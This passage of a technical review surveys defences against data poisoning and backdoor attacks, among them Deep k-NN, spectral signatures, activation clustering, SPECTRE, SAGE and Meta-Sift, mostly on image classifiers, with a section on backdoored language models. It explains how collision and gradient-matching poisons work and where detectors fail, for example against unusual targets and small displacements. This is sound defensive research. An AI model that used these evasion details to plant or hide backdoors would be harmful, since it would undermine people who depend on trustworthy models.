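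By the same arithmetic, the defence should do worse when the target's class is much smaller than the others, because that class can't supply enough votes. In tests with k = 100, the defence began to fail when the target's class was less than 0.7 times as large as the other classes. Copying that class's images before the vote, until the classes were equal in size, restored a nearly perfect success rate.

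### The first tests of Deep k-NN

Peri and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 against two attacks. The first was Shafahi and colleagues' end-to-end attack on a small AlexNet, with 50 poisons for each of 16 targets. The second was the 2019 attack that surrounds the target, with five poisons per target and a head retrained on 500 images. Peri and colleagues counted only attacks that succeeded against an undefended network. They compared the defence with removing the images farthest from their centroids and with removing images at random.

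| Attack | Defence | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Deep k-NN (k = 5,000) | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Collision | Distance to centroid | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Collision | Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10% | 12.5% |
| Surrounding | Deep k-NN (k = 50) | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Surrounding | Distance to centroid | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |
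| Surrounding | Random removal | 47 of 510 | 10% | 33.2% |

The distance score did better than the table suggests. It removes a fixed share of every class, and the second set of figures is consistent with a share of 10%, or five images out of 50. The five farthest images in the poisoned class were therefore almost always the five poisons, and almost all the clean images it removed came from the nine classes the attacker hadn't touched.

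Against collisions, it removed about 50 images from the poisoned class, about half of them poisons. Peri and colleagues call this difference between the two attacks surprising. One possible reason follows from the formula √(D² + r²). The networks in the second test reached about 94% accuracy and the AlexNet only about 75%, so the AlexNet's classes probably overlapped more and a frog among the airplanes wasn't unusually far from the frog centroid. The vote depends only on which class surrounds the image, not on that distance.

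The vote can also miss a poisoned image. Suppose an influence-based attack moves a dog photograph's representation a distance d along a direction in which the representations did not previously vary. By Pythagoras's theorem, its squared distance to every other photograph grows by d², so the order of its neighbours and the vote stay the same, even if d is several class radii. Mahalanobis distance and leverage should catch this photograph.

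| Score | Poison displaced along a low-variance direction | Poison that collides with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid | moderately raised | high if the classes are well separated |
| Mahalanobis distance or leverage | high | usually high, less so if many poisons collide |
| Labels of neighbours | unchanged | label disagrees |

Peri and colleagues acknowledge that their defence relies on poisons gathering near the target and may be weaker when they don't. A collision can also escape detection if the attacker picks an unusual target, such as a fish whose representation lies near those of dogs. A poisoned dog placed there would have dogs among its neighbours, so the defence may not flag its label. Shafahi and colleagues already advise attackers to choose such targets.

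In *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples*, Tonni and Dras (2023) looked for altered texts given to a language model. A detector that combined nearest neighbours with influence functions did better than one based on Mahalanobis distance. The altered texts were test inputs, which do not affect training, so the two detectors may not rank the same way on poisoned training data.

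### Weaker results with smaller changes

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) retested Deep k-NN on CIFAR-10, again with k = 5,000. Each attack used 500 poisons and strictly limited how much each pixel value could change. The table gives their averages over 20 poisoned datasets at the lowest and highest limits.

| Attack | Limit (grey levels) | Success without defence | Poisons found (of 500) | Success after removal |
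|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8 | 15% | 34 | 0% |
| Feature collision | 22 | 35% | 115 | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 8 | 100% | 65 | 20% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 22 | 95% | 219 | 10% |
| Gradient matching | 8 | 75% | 19 | 10% |
| Gradient matching | 22 | 100% | 56 | 5% |

The detection rate is between 4% and 44%, compared with over 99% in the original tests. The number of poisons doesn't explain the difference, since 5,000 is still far more than twice 500. The size of the displacement is a more likely explanation. For all three attacks, the defence found more poisons as the pixel limit rose, which is consistent with a looser limit letting more of them cross into the target's class. The original collision attack had no firm limit, and Peri and colleagues left out the attacks that failed.

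Surprisingly, removing so few poisons stopped many attacks, and the effect looks real for Bullseye Polytope. The poisons that lose the vote are those deepest in the target's class, and these probably contribute most to the attack. The number found also varied widely between datasets, with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 53.

For gradient matching, the comparison is doubtful. The undefended networks had a clean accuracy of 94.9%, while those trained after Deep k-NN removed about 205 of the 50,000 images had 89.7%. Removing 0.4% of the data can't lower accuracy by five percentage points, so the defended networks were probably trained differently. Another defence in the same comparison, Meta-Sift, found only 24 of the 500 poisons at the lowest limit, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 20%. The training procedure may explain much of both drops.

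### Whose extractor should compute the representations?

When the victim trains only a head, the victim's own φ is the right choice for detection, because the attack must move the representation in that extractor to work.

End-to-end training can undo that movement, as it did for Shafahi and colleagues' poisoned frog, and the image would then look clean on all of these scores. The defender therefore needs an extractor from before the poison affected it. Peri and colleagues had one in both tests because they trained φ on clean images before filtering the suspect ones. Someone who trains from random weights on scraped images has no such extractor.

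Geiping and colleagues altered 4% of CIFAR-10 by gradient matching and looked for outliers in the trained victim model's representations. Over six runs, removing the outliers found poisons only slightly more often than guessing. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, similarly predicts that label checks will miss poisons that imitate the class they are labelled as.

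A clean extractor doesn't solve this case either. In the comparison by Han and colleagues, Deep k-NN removed between 186 and 188 clean images on average in all nine combinations of attack and limit, which suggests that it used a single fixed extractor the poisons hadn't affected. Deep k-NN still found at most 56 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, about what one would expect if those poisons never come close to the target in the penultimate layer.

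The defender could instead use a surrogate, a network that the attacker didn't plan for. Collisions transfer poorly, so the poisoned dog may look like a dog in the surrogate, and the vote will keep it. A surrogate is therefore a poor choice for Deep k-NN if the victim uses the network that the attacker did plan for. Comparing the two networks could still help reveal the poison, because few clean photographs of dogs should have fish neighbours in the victim's φ and dog neighbours in the surrogate.

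### Looking for more of the same poison

SAGE, the defence that Han and colleagues propose, uses a surrogate to check whether an image resembles poisons already identified, rather than to look for collisions. The surrogate is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a separate set of small images in 100 classes, so that images of the same class have a high cosine similarity. The defender also needs 22 verified CIFAR-10 images: two clean ones from each class and two poisons.

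Each remaining image gets a score between 0 and 1:

g(x) = Σ exp(τ·simⱼ)·gⱼ / Σ exp(τ·simⱼ)

The sums run over the verified images, simⱼ is the cosine similarity between the representations of x and verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. τ sets how much more the closest images count. If τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 with the two poisons and 0.7 with the two clean images of its class, each poison counts about 13 times as much as each of those clean images. The score is about 0.93 if the other classes are far away. SAGE removes any image that scores 0.5 or more.

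On CIFAR-10, this method found an average of 480 to 500 of the 500 poisons, including those made by gradient matching, and no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time. It removed 1.5–2.0% of the training set, and 35–51% of the removed images were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisons, but the success rate of Bullseye Polytope still fell from 30% to 10%.

The verified clean images have to cover all the classes. When Han and colleagues drew them at random, SAGE removed about 1,500–2,200 clean images and needed about five verified poisons to find most of the other poisons.

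These results suggest that poisons from one attack share something that an unrelated network can detect, even when they don't stand out from their class in the victim's network. But the method needs many poisons. Koh and Liang's attack often needs only one altered photograph, and once a defender has verified it, there are no others to find. Verification is also hard. Han and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with altered pixels and correct labels. Han and colleagues didn't test attackers who deliberately make their poisons dissimilar from one another, or a verified set in which a poison has passed as clean.

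### Images without labels

In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), Gupta and Passerone propose checking web collections before training self-supervised encoders on them. They compute representations with ImageBind, a public encoder with 1.2 billion weights, and train a simple classifier to tell normal images from altered ones.

On a set of 500 normal and 500 altered photographs from ImageNet, a support vector machine classified every held-out image correctly, even after training on only 100 of the photographs. A nearest-neighbour classifier reached 96.7% accuracy with the same 100 training images and 100% with 400. The support vector machine also did best on two sets of face photographs that it hadn't trained on.

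However, Gupta and Passerone altered the images to fool an already trained classifier, changing each pixel value by up to a tenth of the brightness range. They didn't train a network on the altered images to see whether it would misclassify a target, so the images weren't poisons in the sense used here. The detectors were also trained on examples of the same kind of alteration. They did worse on images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Koh and Liang's changes are also small, at most half a grey level.

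Detection also depends on how common the poisoned images are. Half of the images in their main tests were altered, but an attacker might control only 0.01% of a web-scale collection, a figure that Han and colleagues cite as achievable by buying expired web domains. At that rate, a detector that correctly classifies 99% of both poisoned and clean images would find 99 of the 100 poisoned images in a million, but it would also wrongly flag about 10,000 clean ones.

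Deep k-NN can't run on unlabelled images because it counts labels. Gupta and Passerone describe it as a score based on the average distance to the nearest neighbours, which is a different test that would work without labels. A colliding poison would probably pass that test, since its neighbours in the target's class are close by.

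## Can backdoor poisons be found from the spread of a class's representations?

Scoring training images one at a time works poorly when the poisons are few or lie among ordinary members of their class. Backdoor poisons can be easier to detect as a group, because the attacker usually needs dozens or hundreds of examples that share a trigger. If the trigger moves all their representations in the same direction, together they change the spread of the class's representations, even if no single poison looks unusual.

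### Why a trigger can split a class in two

Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to photographs of airplanes and labels them "bird". The images labelled "bird" then include both real birds and marked airplanes. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argue in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that the trained network classifies both as "bird", but uses bird features for the real birds and airplane features together with the mark for the poisoned images. They expected this difference to show in the last hidden layer.

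*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) expects the same split because training rewards a network for amplifying a mark that predicts the label. In its experiments, poisoned and clean images overlapped in pixel space, where ordinary differences between photographs obscure the mark, but separated in the network's later layers.

### The variance that a shifted group adds

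Let ε be the fraction of a class's images that are poisoned, and let Δ now stand for the vector from the mean representation of the clean images to the mean of the poisoned ones. The mean of the whole class lies between the two, at a distance ε|Δ| from the clean mean and (1−ε)|Δ| from the poisoned mean. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so along the direction of Δ the gap between the groups contributes

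(1−ε)·ε²|Δ|² + ε·(1−ε)²|Δ|² = ε(1−ε)|Δ|²

on top of the average variance within the groups. The gap adds nothing in directions at right angles to Δ.

Suppose the representations of the clean and poisoned images each have a variance of 1 in every direction, and 5% of the class is poisoned. If the gap Δ between their means has length 10, it adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75 to the variance along Δ, and the total of 5.75 stands out. If |Δ| is 2, the gap adds only 0.19. With 5,250 images and 2,048 entries per representation, chance alone makes the largest variance in the sample about 2.6, so a rise from 1 to 1.19 would not be detectable.

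The method of Tran and colleagues looks for the direction that the gap has stretched:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute the representation of every training image.
2. In each class, subtract the mean representation and find the direction v along which the class varies most.
3. Score each image by the squared length of its deviation along v.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons expected.
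5. Train a new network from random weights on the remaining images.

In the example with |Δ| = 10, v points almost exactly along Δ. A typical poisoned image lies 9.5 from the class mean and scores about 90, compared with about 1 for a typical clean image.

Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction and

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε

For σ = 1 and ε = 5%, the theorem requires |Δ| to be at least about 11. It then guarantees that some threshold misses less than a fraction ε of the poisons and flags less than a fraction ε of the clean images. This is a loose sense of "separate", because 5% of the clean images is almost as many images as there are poisons.

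The method doesn't suit attacks with a single poison. If one image in 900 is poisoned, ε(1−ε) is about 1/900, so |Δ| must be about 30 to add a variance of 1, and the theorem would require 73. Moving one image's representation by a class radius isn't enough either. The squared radius is roughly the sum of the class's variances over all directions, and the representations of 900 images vary in at most 899 directions. The move therefore adds about as much variance as the average direction already has, but the method uses only the direction with the most variance. So it would probably miss Koh and Liang's altered photographs, whose representations moved about that far.

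### The spectral method on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on backdoors made of one coloured pixel or a small X or L shape. They added 250 or 500 marked and mislabelled images to the 5,000 clean ones in one CIFAR-10 class, then trained a residual network. The main results cover eight attacks. With 250 poisons, the method removed all of them in four cases and left 57 in the worst case. With 500, it left at most seven.

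After retraining, the new networks classified marked test images as the attacker's class at rates within a percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Even the 57 remaining poisons were too few to restore the backdoor. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92–93%, although the method removes images from every class, including the nine that contain no poison.

Some published figures can be used to check the variance formula. Adding marked airplanes to the birds shifted the mean representation of the class by 6.2. If there were 500 airplanes, as in the paper's plots, they made up 9.1% of the class, so |Δ| was about 6.2/0.091 = 68. The formula then gives an added variance of about 380 along Δ. Tran and colleagues list singular values, which can be squared and divided by the number of images to get variances. The largest variance was about 285 for the birds alone and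 473 with the airplanes. With the airplanes, the second largest was 265, close to the old maximum. The airplanes therefore created a new direction of greatest variance, as the theory predicts.

The method removed all but seven of the 500 airplanes even though the theorem's condition did not hold. With σ² = 285, the condition requires a shift of about 137, twice the actual shift. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues say they did not try to find the best constants.

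They also made the clean images more varied by merging cats and dogs into one class of "pets", then poisoned that class with marked cars. The method found every poison. It did almost as well when they instead marked pets and labelled them as cars, missing at most six poisons.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues look for the two groups directly. They train a network on the suspect data and reduce its last hidden layer's activations to ten numbers per example, because distances become less informative in very high dimensions. They then use the k-means algorithm to split each class into two clusters, so that each example is close to the centre of its cluster.

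Because k-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, Chen and colleagues need a further test to decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned. They propose three:

- Relative size: a cluster is suspect if it is smaller than the largest share an attacker could have poisoned. Unpoisoned classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst.
- Silhouette score: this measures how much closer the examples are to their own cluster than to the other one. A score above roughly 0.10 to 0.15 suggests that the class really consists of two groups.
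- Exclusionary reclassification: the defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. Clean images mostly get their own label back, whereas poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from.

Chen and colleagues found reclassification the most reliable method. They divided the number of examples classified under their own label by the number assigned to the most common other class. This ratio was at most 0.13 for the poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for the clean ones. The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes overlapped. The poisoned class of warning signs scored 0.09, the same as its clean version, and two clean digit classes scored 0.11, higher than one of the poisoned digit classes.

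On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the representations correctly sorted 99.97% of the images into clean and poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, barely better than chance. Clustering the representations made no errors on traffic signs with a sticker as the trigger, or on film reviews with a made-up signature as the trigger. Its accuracy also stayed above 99.9% when the poisoned class merged the digits 7, 8 and 9, or when the poisons came from several classes.

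These conditions were easy because the triggers were conspicuous and poisons made up between 10% and 33% of the class. The variance formula suggests that k-means can fail with fewer poisons or a smaller shift. On unreduced representations, k-means chooses the split that explains the most variance. Separating the poisons explains ε(1−ε)|Δ|², while cutting a bell-shaped clean class in half along its widest direction explains about 0.64 times the variance in that direction. With unit variance and 5% poison, k-means isolates the poisons only if |Δ| is above about 3.7. Below that, it cuts the clean images in half, and each half contains some of the poisons.

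### Whitening and SPECTRE

The spectral method and clustering detect a shift only if it is large compared with the class's widest natural variation. Suppose the clean images have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the poisons, 5% of the class, are shifted by 6 in the narrow direction. The shift raises the variance in the narrow direction from 1 to 2.71, which is far below 100. The spectral method therefore scores images along the wide direction, where poisoned and clean images look alike, and removes mostly clean images.

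A defender who knew how the clean images varied could whiten the data, dividing each direction by its clean standard deviation. The variances would then be 1 in the wide direction and 2.71 in the narrow one, and the spectral method would choose the right direction. But the defender has only the mixture, and whitening with its covariance makes every variance exactly 1, which erases the signal. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), a paper about models that many devices train together, proves that in such a case the direction of greatest variance is effectively random, so filtering along it need not lower the share of poison.

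*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) finds poisons using robust estimates, which a small fraction of corrupted examples can't distort much. It first projects a class's representations from 4,096 dimensions onto the k directions in which the class varies most. It then robustly estimates the mean and covariance of the clean images, whitens all the images with these estimates, and removes those with the highest scores.

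Their score is a compromise between the squared length of the whitened vector (a squared Mahalanobis distance), which counts all directions equally, and the squared deviation along the direction of greatest variance, which ignores all other directions. It weights each direction by how far its variance exceeds 1, so the direction of greatest variance counts about 55 times as much as a direction with no excess. In a test with one trigger pixel and 500 poisons, the squared length missed 3 poisons, the single direction missed 118, and their score missed none.

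The results depend heavily on k, the number of directions kept. Too small a k can discard the direction that separates the poisons, while too large a k makes the robust estimate fail. With k fixed at 20, SPECTRE found none of the poisons in at least one experiment. Hayase and colleagues therefore try many values of k and keep the one that gives the highest average score. This raised the share of poisons found to 87% in the worst experiment and 98% on average. The same average score also identified the attacked class in every test where the backdoor worked more than a third of the time.

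They compared the three methods by poisoning the "deer" class of CIFAR-10 with truck images marked with a trigger. The periodic trigger is a faint striped pattern over the whole image. The table shows how often the retrained network classified marked trucks as deer.

| Trigger | Poisons | No defence | Spectral method | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
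| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Periodic | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Periodic | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 0.1% |
| Periodic | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

Clustering failed in every test, even though Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster to remove images from. The spectral method failed on all but the strongest one-pixel attack, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Tran and colleagues, who removed at least 193 of 250 poisons in all eight main tests. The two groups used the same dataset and similar networks but different class pairs and triggers, so the method's success seems to depend on details that a defender can't know in advance.

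Hayase and colleagues suggest that a failed defence can strengthen a backdoor by removing clean images, as in the row with 125 one-pixel poisons, where the figure rose from 62.7% to 83.4%. But removing 187 clean deer would raise the share of poison in the class only from 2.4% to 2.5%, so the rise more likely reflects differences between training runs.

SPECTRE also worked on a clean-label backdoor, in which the attacker alters real images of deer to make them hard to classify and adds a patch to the corners, so that the network learns to rely on the patch. With 125 poisons from one version of this attack, the spectral method found one, clustering found 17 and SPECTRE found all 125. In an ablation, the robust estimate mattered most when poisons were few. With 125 one-pixel poisons, SPECTRE found none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening.

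The guarantee for the robust estimate doesn't apply to these experiments. It assumes that the clean representations follow a bell-shaped distribution and requires on the order of k²/ε² examples, which is 160,000 for k = 20 and ε = 5%, ignoring constant factors. Each class had only about 5,000, so the evidence for SPECTRE is its measured results.

### When the groups don't separate

All three methods assume that the network represents poisoned and clean images differently. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers can violate this assumption and gives the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as an example. Tran and colleagues often removed every poison in that same setting. Both can be true because poisoned images can be hard to isolate by clustering and still increase the spread of the class's representations along one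 direction.

Training may also pull the groups together. In Granziol's backdoored network, images with the trigger ended up close to the mean of the attacker's class in the penultimate layer. Tran and colleagues got their best results earlier in the network, from the second-to-last block. Perhaps the trigger's signal is already strong there, but the network hasn't yet pulled together all the images with the same label. On handwritten digits, however, Chen and colleagues found that the last hidden layer alone worked better than several layers combined.

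*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) independently tested SPECTRE on distilled data, in which a training set is compressed into a small number of synthetic images. SPECTRE detected the backdoored images in some cases, including one based on photographs of house numbers, but couldn't separate them in data distilled from CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that SPECTRE isn't a reliable defence against its attack. Covariance is harder to estimate from so few images, so the result is weaker evidence about full-sized datasets.

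Separation may also require training on the poison. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for patterns that act like triggers in unpoisoned networks. When it applied activation clustering to clean images mixed with images carrying such a pattern, the silhouette scores overlapped with those of clean images alone, and many clean sets scored higher. The results show that an image can trigger a wrong answer without belonging to a distinct group. They don't contradict the argument about amplified signals, because training gave these networks no reason to learn a separate feature for the pattern.

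Targeted clean-label poisons can violate the assumption for another reason. The gradient-matching poisons of Geiping and colleagues lay among clean images in the penultimate layer, so |Δ| was close to zero and there was little extra variance to detect. Attackers can also design poisons to avoid separation, which weakens the methods described here.

The opposite error is also possible, because a class can contain two groups without being poisoned. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, point out that finding a cluster doesn't prove its members were mislabelled. The attack they study has no trigger. The attacker adds images of an object outside the network's known classes and labels them as one of those classes, so that the network accepts the unknown object as a member of that class. A defender who found those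 images as a cluster would still have to look at them to learn whether they were poison or an unusual variety of the class.

### Finding clean images instead of poisoned ones

Some defences need a small reference set of images that the defender knows to be clean. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) show in *META-SIFT* that a detector using 100 reference images caught 99.95% of backdoored images when all 100 were clean, but 3.11% when one was poisoned.

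Choosing the images with the lowest spectral scores did not reliably yield clean images when Zeng and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, taking 100 images per class. In a backdoor test with a third of the attacked class poisoned, 24 of the 100 chosen images were poisons, compared with 33 expected from a random choice. In a feature-collision test with a tenth of the class poisoned, 13 of the 100 were poisons, compared with 10 expected at random.

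The first result partly follows from the geometry. When 5% of a class is poisoned, the mean of the poisoned images is 19 times as far from the class mean as the mean of the clean images is. This ratio falls to 2 when a third of the class is poisoned and to 1 when half is. A larger share of poison spreads the class's representations more, but it also pulls the class mean towards the poisons, so a low score is weaker evidence that an image is clean.

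Their own method, Meta-Sift, uses a network's loss rather than spread. It splits the data so that a network trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other, because a network trained on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones. Testing every split is impossible, so it gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights during training. It repeats this five times, averages the weights over randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images, and keeps the images with the highest weights.

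In all twelve attack settings on CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images Meta-Sift chose contained no poison. Choosing a clean subset is easier than finding every poison, which may explain why Meta-Sift missed most of the poisons in one of Han and colleagues' tests. On traffic signs, it could select about 10% of the images without including poisons when the attacker had flipped labels, but for a clean-label backdoor its precision fell when it selected more than about 5%.

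A clean reference set can sometimes be small. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) treats a backdoor as a direction in the network's internal representations and uses it to correct the network's answers at inference time. The method needs the centroid of some clean images to estimate the direction, and about ten images were enough for most attacks. It also needs a detector to supply images that carry the trigger, but in most cases it worked nearly as well when 10% or 20% of the supplied images were actually clean.

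Training loss can also separate the groups. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) starts from the observation that networks learn a backdoor more easily than the ordinary task, so most poisons have a low loss. Some clean images have an equally low loss, so a single cut-off is unreliable. The method therefore keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss and trains the network to do badly on the rest. The 10,000 images with the lowest loss in the resulting network contain a very high share of poisons. Repeating the process produces a strongly backdoored network, which is used as a reference to find the remaining poisons.

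### Hidden states of language models

The same ideas apply to language models, with the last hidden state in place of the penultimate-layer representation. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral method to models of program code. The attacks it studied succeeded every time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) plotted the final-layer hidden states of several inputs to backdoored language models. Inputs with a trigger formed clusters clearly apart from normal inputs, and backdoors with different triggers and effects appeared in similar places. The plots support the assumption of separability, but they use t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together without preserving the distances between groups, so they don't show how large the shift is compared with the ordinary spread. The points were also coloured using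 prior knowledge of which inputs had triggers.

A trigger can also leave traces elsewhere in the network. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that, in a model that answers questions about pictures, a trigger changed how attention was divided between the picture and the text. Attention determines how much each part of the input affects the others. The paper's detection method caught 97% of triggered inputs when 1% of the training data was poisoned. At 0.1%, the backdoor didn't work, so there was nothing to detect.

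Poisoned examples can also be detected from their training gradients, without relying on a cluster. *GradSentry* (2026) computes the singular values of each example's gradient during language model fine-tuning and summarises them as an entropy, which is low if a few directions carry most of the gradient and high if many directions share it. Poisoned examples had higher entropy than clean ones, and the method sets its threshold from the distribution of scores across the dataset. It doesn't compare examples in pairs, and it worked at different poisoning rates and with little data. Its experiments cover fine-tuning on example answers, not the much larger pretraining stage, and computing a gradient for every example can take a lot of memory.

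GradSentry, the spectral method, activation clustering and SPECTRE all need the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model often doesn't have. *ToxScreen* (2026), which tests ways to detect poisoned language models, points out that an attacker may also have deleted the poisoned examples. Without that data, an auditor can't compute the spread of a class or the entropy of a gradient, and has to search for the trigger by examining the model.

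## Can training limit what a small input change does?

Filters work only if they can recognise the poison. A defender can also leave the poisoned images in the training set and train so that they do less harm. On frozen features, the influence formula implies that the defender can either make φ less sensitive to small pixel changes or make the head's weights harder to shift. The defender can also push the classes apart, so that a poison's features have to move farther. If all of this fails, the remaining option is to trace the poison from the damage it does.

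### Penalising the Jacobian

The most direct way to make φ less sensitive is to add the size of its Jacobian to the training loss:

loss + μ‖J‖_F²

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing J in full for Inception v3 would take 2,048 backward passes per image, one for each entry of the representation, but a single pass gives an estimate. The defender draws a vector v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1 and differentiates v · φ(x) with respect to the pixels. The squared length of the result equals ‖J‖_F² on average.

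The largest singular value of J can't exceed ‖J‖_F, so a small penalty also limits the effect of a small change made in the attacker's best direction. But a network can lower the penalty by shrinking its representations and enlarging the head's weights to compensate. The penalty therefore has to be measured relative to the class radius, or training has to fix the scale of the representations. The penalty also describes only very small changes to the training images, and Sabour and colleagues found that the Jacobian at an image predicts little beyond the first steps of an attack.

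Limiting the Lipschitz constant of every layer avoids this last problem, because the product of the limits bounds how much the layers together can enlarge a change of any size to any image. The 2017 paper *Parseval Networks* does this by keeping the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular and of equal length, so that a layer can hardly enlarge a change.

Photographs are far enough apart that a stable φ could separate them. With the rough pixel-space class radius of 130 used earlier, a typical dog and a typical fish are at least 180 apart. If their representations need to be 2.4 class radii apart in representation space, a gain of about 0.013 class radii per unit of pixel distance is enough for that pair. An invisible haze of length 1.0 would then move a representation by about 1% of a class radius, far less than the full radius that Koh and Liang observed. The hard part is finding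 such a φ by training while still classifying new photographs accurately.

### Training against simulated poisons

In ordinary adversarial training, the program alters the images before each update, raising their loss as much as a pixel limit allows. Geiping and colleagues, who also devised the gradient-matching attack, adapted this to poisoning. For each batch of images, their method has four steps:

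1. Split the batch at random into "poisons" and "targets".
2. Give the targets a wrong label, the one most common among the poisons.
3. Alter the poisons with five steps of gradient matching, so that training on them would teach the network the wrong label.
4. Train on the altered poisons and the unaltered targets, all with their original labels.

A real attacker takes 250 steps because they have to prepare the poisons in advance on a substitute network. The defender has the actual network at its current stage of training, so a few steps are enough.

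The table shows the results against Bullseye Polytope, the collision attack that surrounds the target with poisons. The attacker altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 images by up to 16 grey levels, and the victim retrained only the head of a ResNet-18.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 min |
| Random noise | 90% | 90.5% | 9 min |
| Adversarial training, 8 levels | 5% | 77.8% | 42 min |
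| Adversarial training, 16 levels | 5% | 59.0% | 43 min |
| Simulated poisons, 25% of each batch | 90% | 91.2% | 31 min |
| Simulated poisons, 50% | 70% | 89.8% | 35 min |
| Simulated poisons, 75% | 10% | 88.6% | 40 min |
| Spectral method | 0% | 92.1% | 9 min |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 7 min |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so 5% is one successful attack and 10% is two. Ordinary adversarial training stops the attack but lowers accuracy by at least 14 percentage points. Training on simulated poisons gives about the same protection, lowers accuracy by 3.3 points, and takes five times the computing time.

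The two filters did even better, with almost no downside. But Geiping and colleagues set them using the exact number of poisons, and 500 images colliding with one target are easy to filter. When the attacker used gradient matching and the victim trained from scratch, the filters gave much weaker protection, while training on simulated poisons cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 0%.

Training against gradient matching also protected against other attacks. It cut the success rate of Shafahi and colleagues' collision attack on a retrained head from 100% to 0%, and that of a backdoor attack with a hidden trigger from 56% to 3%. The attackers knew about the defence and trained any substitute networks they needed in the same way. The protection weakened as the attacker poisoned more of the data, up to all of one class.

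The network learns to resist the kind of change it trains on, which limits the method's protection against visible triggers. Geiping and colleagues tested two four-by-four-pixel patches as triggers, one random noise and the other a logo. Training with noise patches lowered the noise trigger's success rate from 70% to 30%, but the logo's only from 80% to 66%. Training with patches cut from other photographs lowered both to about 26%, and clean accuracy fell by about half a percentage point or less.

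### Is the displacement smaller?

The best evidence that this training changes φ itself comes from freezing the defended φ and training an ordinary head on the poisoned data. Bullseye Polytope then succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 100% for an ordinary base network and 10% when the defence also covered the head, so most of the protection came from φ.

In plots of the defended network, the poisons no longer gather around the target, even though the attacker knew φ exactly and aimed for the target's representation. So changes of 16 grey levels probably no longer move the poisons' representations close to the target's. Geiping and colleagues don't measure displacements, though, so φ may have become less sensitive or the classes may lie farther apart.

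At least part of the benefit is unrelated to how far the poisons' representations move. Some poisons ended up near the target, but the defended network assigned them to the target's class, against their labels. A collision works only if training fits the poison's label, and here it didn't. One possible reason is that the defended network was less confident about clean images, so those images constrained the final layer more strongly.

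The defence also stopped gradient matching in networks trained from scratch, where the poisons don't collide with the target in the first place.

### Pushing the classes apart

Another approach is to change where the classes lie without trying to reduce sensitivity. *Preventing Clean Label Poisoning using Gaussian Mixture Loss* (Yaseen, Aadil and Sargsyan, 2020) trains φ with a loss that models each class's representations as a Gaussian distribution around a learned mean. One term in the loss penalises representations far from their class's mean, and a margin pushes the means apart.

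They gave every cloud the same spread in all directions. The log-likelihood of a representation h in class k is then

−½‖h − μₖ‖² + a constant

where μₖ is the class mean. Expanding the square gives −½‖h‖² + μₖ · h − ½‖μₖ‖². The first term is the same for every class, so the classifier is still a linear head, with the class means as its weights. Discarding images with a low likelihood is the same as discarding those far from the mean of their labelled class. The loss therefore doesn't provide a new test for poison, but by pushing the classes apart it may make this simple distance test work better against collisions.

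Yaseen and colleagues used Shafahi and colleagues' method to make 100 collision poisons for each dataset. On handwritten digits, the poisons for an ordinary network looked normal, but those for the new network had visible marks. The likelihoods of poisoned and clean digits were also well separated.

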